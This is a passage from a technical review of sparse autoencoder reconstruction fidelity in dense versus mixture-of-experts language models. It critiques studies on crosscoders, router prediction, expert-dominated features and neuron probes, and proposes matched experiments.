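Comparing the SAEs from the two 2024 studies doesn't help either, because those on plain MLPs had more than four times as many features per dimension but were trained on about one-seventieth as many tokens, and the outputs of Gemma 2 were normalized. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be better than transcoders for tracing a model's computations, partly because they learn fewer neuron features. But they did not study such SAEs in depth and had no plain MLPs for comparison.

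The most relevant comparison of a model with plain MLPs and one with gated MLPs is still between crosscoders on Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, but differences in training could explain the gap. Those crosscoders also use activations from the middle of the model at several checkpoints, not the output of a single MLP.

The same two models could be used for a better test, because they match in size and normalization type and neither normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Training TopK SAEs on both models' MLP outputs with the same recipe, at several values of L0, would give a first estimate of how gating affects SAE fidelity. Training transcoders at the same layers would show whether the ranking from 2024 reverses on a gated MLP without sandwich norm. The models still differ in training data and in whether attention and MLP run in parallel, so only a large difference between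 their results would suggest an effect of gating.

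## Evidence on mixture-of-experts models

Expert routing could make activations easier to encode, because each token uses only a few experts, or harder, because one dictionary has to cover all the experts. Testing this requires a dense model and an MoE model that are otherwise similar. One published comparison comes close, but its two models are very small and it does not settle whether fidelity differs. Some SAEs on full-size MoE models have published reconstruction scores but no matching SAEs on dense models. Qwen-Scope has closely matched SAEs on dense and MoE models, but the Qwen Team's account of training them does not report reconstruction scores.

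### A dense and an MoE model in one crosscoder

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer language models, one dense and one MoE, for two passes over the same billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The models have the same number of active parameters, so the MoE model has more parameters in total. Its training also included a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts.

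They then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer of both models. As in the crosscoders on Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, each feature has one score per token but a separate decoder vector for each model. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the lengths of feature $i$'s decoder vectors for the dense and the MoE model, the measure

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}+1\right)$$

is 0 for a feature that only the MoE model uses, 1 for one that only the dense model uses, and 0.5 for one with equally long vectors in both.

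| Type of feature | $\Delta$ | Number | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | below 0.3 | 910 | more often than shared features |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | – |
| Dense-only | above 0.7 | 3,226 | less often than shared features |

The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the combined variance in the two models' activations, but this single figure doesn't show which model was easier to reconstruct. Suppose the MoE model supplied 90% of the combined variance and had an FVU of 0.10, while the dense model had an FVU of 0.40. The combined FVU would be $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.40=0.13$, which matches the 87%. Swapping the two models' figures would give the same total.

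The feature counts are hard to interpret without a separate FVU for each model. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model has more specialized representations and the dense model has broader ones. But the 910 features specific to the MoE model are active more often than the shared ones, and features that are active on many tokens are usually general. The counts could also mean that each expert has its own rarely used features, which the crosscoder is too narrow to include. The crosscoder would then learn only the MoE model's most common features, which would be few and frequently active, and the MoE model would have the higher FVU. If the MoE model simply needed fewer features, its FVU should be no higher than the dense model's.

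The classification into shared and unshared features has problems of its own:

- A feature counts as dense-only as soon as its MoE vector is less than 60% as long as its dense one, so the MoE model may still use it.
- Decoder vectors grow with the activations they reconstruct. If the dense model's activations were twice as long overall, a feature that both models use equally would have a $\Delta$ of 0.75 and count as dense-only. Chaudhari and colleagues don't mention rescaling the two sets of activations to the same size.
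- Two models trained separately have no common coordinate system. The same concept could lie along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other.

The last problem also affects how Chaudhari and colleagues built the crosscoder. At first, many features counted as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. One would expect this even for concepts that both models represent, but Chaudhari and colleagues took it as a sign that the method overestimates what the models have in common. To correct for the supposed overestimate, they designated some features as shared in advance and made each of these use the same decoder vector for both models. Such a feature can reconstruct both models' activations well only if the models happen to represent the concept in the same direction. Separate SAEs might therefore explain more than 87% of the variance at the same L0.

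### SAEs on OLMoE and gpt-oss

Ordinary SAEs can at least encode the activations of full-size MoE models. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used SAEs to explain how routers choose experts, and reported reconstruction scores for OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. All the SAEs read the residual stream just before a layer's attention block.

| Subject model | Layer | Share of depth | L0 | FVU |
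|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 3 | 19% | 32 | 0.007 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 | 44% | 32 | 0.024 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 11 | 69% | 32 | 0.064 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 15 | 94% | 32 | 0.218 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 17% | 64 / 128 | 0.050 / 0.037 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 33% | 64 / 128 | 0.101 / 0.077 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 50% | 64 / 128 | 0.172 / 0.137 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 67% | 64 / 128 | 0.232 / 0.191 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 83% | 64 / 128 | 0.146 / 0.117 |

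Lasy and colleagues trained the OLMoE SAEs themselves on 100 million tokens, using the TopK rule and 32,768 features (an expansion factor of 16). For gpt-oss they used publicly released BatchTopK SAEs with 131,072 features (an expansion factor of about 45). Dead features can't explain the differences in FVU, since at most 4.1% of features were dead in any OLMoE SAE and at most 0.9% in any gpt-oss SAE.

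The gpt-oss SAEs have more features per dimension than the OLMoE SAEs and at least twice as many active features, which should lower their error. Yet at about two-thirds of the depth, FVU is 0.232 in gpt-oss with 64 active features and 0.064 in OLMoE with 32. Both models use experts, RMSNorm and gated MLPs, so none of these three choices can explain the gap. The gap is also larger than most of the differences one might hope to detect between dense and MoE models.

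Massive activations might explain this. An FVU of 0.007 with 32 active features is close to the values Delisle and Tan measured on dense models with a dominant first principal component, such as 0.008 on Llama 3.1 8B. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in gpt-oss. Lasy and colleagues don't give PC1 shares, so the 90% used here is a guess. If PC1 held 90% of the variance at layer 7 of OLMoE and the SAE reconstructed it almost perfectly, a total FVU of 0.024 would mean a content FVU of about 0.24, which is higher than the total FVU of 0.172 halfway through gpt-oss. A PC1 share that declines in late layers, as it does in Pythia-1.4B, could also produce the steep rise in OLMoE's FVU with depth.

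### Poor reconstruction and routing prediction

A reconstruction error matters more in an MoE model if it removes the information that routers use. To measure how much of this information the SAE features retain, Lasy and colleagues trained a logistic-regression classifier for each expert. Each classifier uses only the SAE's feature scores for a token to predict whether the router selects that expert. They averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over all experts. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on only the largest raw coordinates of the residual stream at each token.

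| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | SAE features, L0 of 64 | SAE features, L0 of 128 | 128 raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.569 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.638 |
| 12 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.586 |
| 16 | 0.297 | 0.439 | 0.559 |
| 20 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.630 |

Layer 16 has the highest FVU and the weakest prediction, and it is the only layer where raw coordinates predict routing better than SAE features. The stream there evidently contains the routing information, but the SAE features don't capture it well. The SAE with 128 active features has a lower FVU than the one with 64 and predicts routing much better. Most of this improvement remains even when the classifier is given only 64 of the 128 active features (0.400), so having more inputs doesn't fully explain it.

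The five layers give little support to Lasy and colleagues' further claim that reconstruction quality correlates with routing prediction across layers. Layer 4 has the lowest FVU but the second-weakest prediction, and the rank correlation between FVU and F1 is only −0.3 for the sparser SAEs and −0.1 for the others. At layer 8, the SAE with the lower FVU predicts routing slightly worse. Comparing the two models gives no clearer pattern. Layer 11 of OLMoE has less than half the FVU of layer 12 of gpt-oss (0.064 and 0.137), but the F1 scores are almost equal (0.740 and 0.730).

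The relationship could be weak partly because the SAE reads the stream before the attention block, while the router reads it afterwards. The SAE's features lack whatever attention adds in between, however small the SAE's error. A more direct test of whether SAE errors cause routing jumps would be to feed the reconstruction back into the model and count how many experts change in each later layer. Repeating the test with random errors of equal length would show whether SAE errors are unusually likely to change the routing.

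### The dense and MoE pairs in Qwen-Scope

The *RouterInterp* comparison includes no dense counterpart to OLMoE or gpt-oss. Qwen-Scope covers two dense models, each of which can be paired with an MoE model of the same width. The Qwen Team trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of all four base models, and for each model released a version with 32K features and an L0 of 50.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
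|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | dense | MoE | dense | MoE |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Total parameters | 1.7B | 30B | 2B | 35B |
| Active parameters, roughly | 1.7B | 3B | 2B | 3B |
| Layers | 28 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| Layers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth | 7, 14, 21 | 12, 24, 36 | 6, 12, 18 | 10, 20, 30 |

These pairs match in width, L0, expansion factor and SAE recipe, which removes the largest obstacles to a fair comparison. The Qwen Team report that almost all their SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features, but they give no FVU or loss increase in their description of the training. The Qwen-Scope scores from Delisle and Tan are for Qwen3-8B, which is dense and twice as wide, so they can't replace the missing measurements. Because the SAEs are public, anyone with the hardware to run a 35B model could make those measurements on both pairs without training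 anything.

A difference within a pair would still have several possible explanations. The MoE models are 67–71% deeper and have more active parameters and many more total parameters. They probably also predict text better, in which case the same reconstruction error could raise their loss more. In the Qwen3 pair, only the dense model has tied embeddings.

The removal of extreme activations is a less obvious difference. The Qwen Team say that such activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so their filter probably removed more of the dense model's activations than of the MoE model's. Delisle and Tan point out that the release doesn't specify the exact threshold. An experimenter should therefore apply one rule for excluding tokens to both models and report the share of tokens removed from each.

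The Qwen3.5 pair is a useful check. If the MoE model had the higher content FVU in both pairs, at all three depths, a peculiarity of one model would be an unlikely cause. Other differences common to both pairs, such as depth and total size, could still explain the result.

The wider SAEs that the Qwen Team released for the MoE models don't help distinguish between the two predictions about routing, because they change both width and sparsity, with 128K features and an L0 of 100. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, going from 32K features and an L0 of 50 to 128K and 100 lowers the error from 0.45 to 0.35. The extra width alone would lower it to 0.39, and the higher L0 alone to 0.41. If an MoE model's error fell by more than the formula predicts, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

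### SAEs on the output of an MoE layer

All these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, but any effect of routing should be stronger at the output of the MoE layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained SAEs on this output at three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with $2^{20}$ features (an expansion factor of 512) and an L0 of 100.

| Layer (of 48) | FVU | Features with one dominant expert | Two | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
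| 4 | 0.126 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 0.251 | 62.1% | 23.0% | 13.6% |
| 46 | 0.076 | 56.7% | 36.0% | 3.7% |

Zhuo and colleagues trained each SAE on about 3.2 billion activations from a mixture of ordinary text, reasoning traces and instruction data. They started with 1,000 active features and lowered the number to 100 over the first 10,000 steps. There were no dead features, since every feature was active at least once across 1.5 billion held-out tokens.

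At layer 30, about a quarter of the variance (0.251) was still unexplained, though routing isn't necessarily the cause. Zhuo and colleagues note that middle layers are generally harder for SAEs, and He and colleagues found the same dip for feedforward outputs in the dense Qwen3-4B. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a somewhat higher error, about 0.29, for a million features and an L0 of 100. But the formula describes the residual stream of GPT-4, which is itself reportedly an MoE model, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, so it can't serve as a dense baseline in any comparison of dense and MoE models.

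### Features with one or two dominant experts

The last three columns of the table come from splitting each feature's score into contributions from the active experts. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over all tokens, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1 for each feature. An expert dominates a feature if its rescaled share is at least 0.2. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.008.

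Between 85% and 93% of features have one or two dominant experts, and different experts mostly dominate different features. For a typical pair of experts, the features that both dominate make up about 0.01% of those that at least one dominates, and roughly 40% of pairs have no such features in common. On average, an expert is the only dominant one for 46–59% of the features it dominates.

These results favor the prediction that an MoE layer needs a wide dictionary. A million features may seem excessive for a whole layer, but it is a modest number for each expert. Divided equally, it comes to 8,192 features per expert, or four per dimension of the model. A dictionary of 32K features at the same site would have only 256 per expert.

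The SAE's width may also have contributed to the result. Wide SAEs tend to learn narrow features, such as one active only at the comparison operator of a binary search. If a feature is active in only one kind of context, the router will tend to choose the same experts each time, and the same expert will usually contribute most. At layer 30, the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51% and the next largest 18.5%, so an expert that always contributed most would be the only one above the threshold. Contributions to a feature active in many contexts would come from more experts. Repeating the analysis with narrower SAEs would show how much the dominance results depend on width.

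Some concentration would also occur with features unrelated to particular experts. Suppose two experts have router weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the dot products of their outputs with a feature's encoder row vary independently around zero with equal spread. The first expert's weighted contribution then has a variance proportional to 0.36 and the second's to 0.16. When the total score is high, the first expert supplies on average $0.36/(0.36+0.16)=69\%$ of it, more than its 60% weight. Zhuo and colleagues show that contributions are more concentrated than router weights, but part of that difference could arise this way, because they look only at features with scores high enough to be active.

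A dense control would also help here. An experimenter could divide the hidden units of a dense MLP into 128 arbitrary groups and count how many groups dominate each SAE feature. If most features still had one or two dominant groups, the concentration would have little to do with routing.

#### How coherent is an expert?

A feature's dominant expert may specialize in one subject or cover several. At layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues found that 86.7% of one expert's sampled features concern Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from the other experts. Another expert's features concern algorithms as well as exercise and health.

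Lasy and colleagues found much more of this mixing in OLMoE and gpt-oss. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predict when it is chosen, and they sorted all features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one if they all concerned a single subject and 16.6 if they were assigned at random. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and the names of herbs and spices.

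Zhuo and colleagues describe what an expert outputs, while Lasy and colleagues describe which input features lead the router to select it. The Java expert is one of the clearest examples in its layer.

Whether an expert's features share a theme matters little for reconstruction. An SAE with enough features can store "herbs" and "preprocessor directives" as separate directions whether they come from one expert or two. The number of different directions the experts use in total determines how wide the SAE must be.

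### Neurons inside experts

There is better evidence that routing affects single neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP or expert. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well small groups of neurons identify 58 labelled concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of LaTeX code, in 12 dense and MoE models paired by number of active parameters. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a linear classifier on these alone. They repeated this for $k$ from 1 to 64, in every layer and expert, and kept the best result.

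A classifier using a single neuron from an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly. With a single neuron from a dense model, it did much worse and needed more neurons to catch up. MoE models that activate a smaller share of their experts also did better. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. Total size doesn't seem to explain the advantage over dense models, because OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters, though the two were trained on different data.

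Comparing best results favors MoE models somewhat because they have more candidates. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), while a dense model with 28 layers has only 28 candidates. If all candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random error, the best of 6,144 would score about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 28 about 2.

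The random errors are also larger for experts. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept but tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000, with 78 set aside for testing, compared with 1,250 test tokens for a dense MLP.

Restricting the test to routed tokens can also inflate a neuron's score through the router's selection of tokens. Suppose the router sends an expert mostly tokens with the concept, so that 95% of its test tokens are positive. A classifier that always predicts the concept then has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. Its F1 would also be the same for every $k$, much like the nearly flat curves of the MoE models. Balancing the classes again after routing, or testing each expert's neurons on all tokens and counting unrouted ones as zero, would separate the neuron's contribution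 from the router's.

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of whole experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 when another language model used them to recognize new examples. Lasy and colleagues applied the same method to OLMoE and gpt-oss and got scores of 0.31 and 0.38. They used a stricter definition of a match and many more negative examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in the original test, but only 0.26 with the 15% share of positives that Lasy and colleagues used.

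### Clean neurons and SAE error

Even if neurons in experts are easier to interpret individually, SAEs might not reconstruct MoE activations any better, because an SAE doesn't depend on single neurons having a clear meaning. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one concept activates them in the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and another in the pattern (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so each is hard to interpret on its own. But if only one concept occurs at a time, an SAE can learn the two patterns as features and reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. An SAE could achieve the same result on a layer with a separate neuron for each concept, where the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

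The number of neurons active at once matters more. Suppose each of eight active experts has 10 perfectly clean neurons active on a token, all contributing equally to the layer's output in perpendicular directions. An SAE with 100 active features can represent all 80 contributions. If each expert instead has 40 such neurons active, there are 320 contributions, and the SAE captures only 100 of them, or 31% of the output's squared length, even though the neurons are just as clean.

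A concept test also covers much less than a reconstruction. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best neuron for each of 58 concepts, so a layer can score well if a few dozen of its neurons each match a concept cleanly. FVU measures error over everything the layer outputs, including the output of neurons that match no labelled concept. The SAE also has to recover each contribution from a sum in which thousands of output directions overlap. Even on the Sparse Transformer, where the units are interpretable and only 8 are active at a time, an SAE trained on the output didn't recover the true directions well.

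Whether experts have fewer active neurons per token or use fewer output directions is a separate empirical question. Another probing test would be less informative about SAE fidelity than counting, in matched dense and MoE models, how many neurons are needed to account for 90% of the squared length of the layer's output.

### A better-matched pair

While designing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and an MoE model that would suit this purpose. Both have 1.3 billion active parameters and were trained on 130 billion tokens with the same configuration. The dense model's MLPs have 8,192 hidden units. Each MoE layer has 64 experts of 1,024 units and activates 8 of them, so it also uses 8,192 units per token. The MoE model has 6.9 billion parameters in total. This scale is far more realistic than five layers and a billion tokens.

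The MoE model needed only about a third as many tokens to match the dense model's final performance. An SAE study could therefore compare the dense model with two MoE checkpoints. The final one was trained on the same amount of text as the dense model, and one from around 43 billion tokens predicts text about equally well. If SAEs increased loss more in the final MoE checkpoint than in the dense model, but not in the earlier checkpoint, the cause would probably be better predictions rather than routing.

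In a related experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues varied the number of experts while keeping both active and total parameters fixed.

| Experts | Hidden units per expert | Active experts | Possible combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 1 | 8 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 4 | 35,960 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 8 | 4.4 billion |

Every model in this series activates one-eighth of its experts. If that share determines how clean the neurons are, as Herbst and colleagues suggest, all three models should score about the same on a concept test. Training SAEs on the same models would show whether fidelity depends on how finely a layer divides its parameters. With matched training and total size, a difference in content FVU between 8 and 64 experts would be much stronger evidence for an effect of routing than any difference between OLMoE and gpt-oss.
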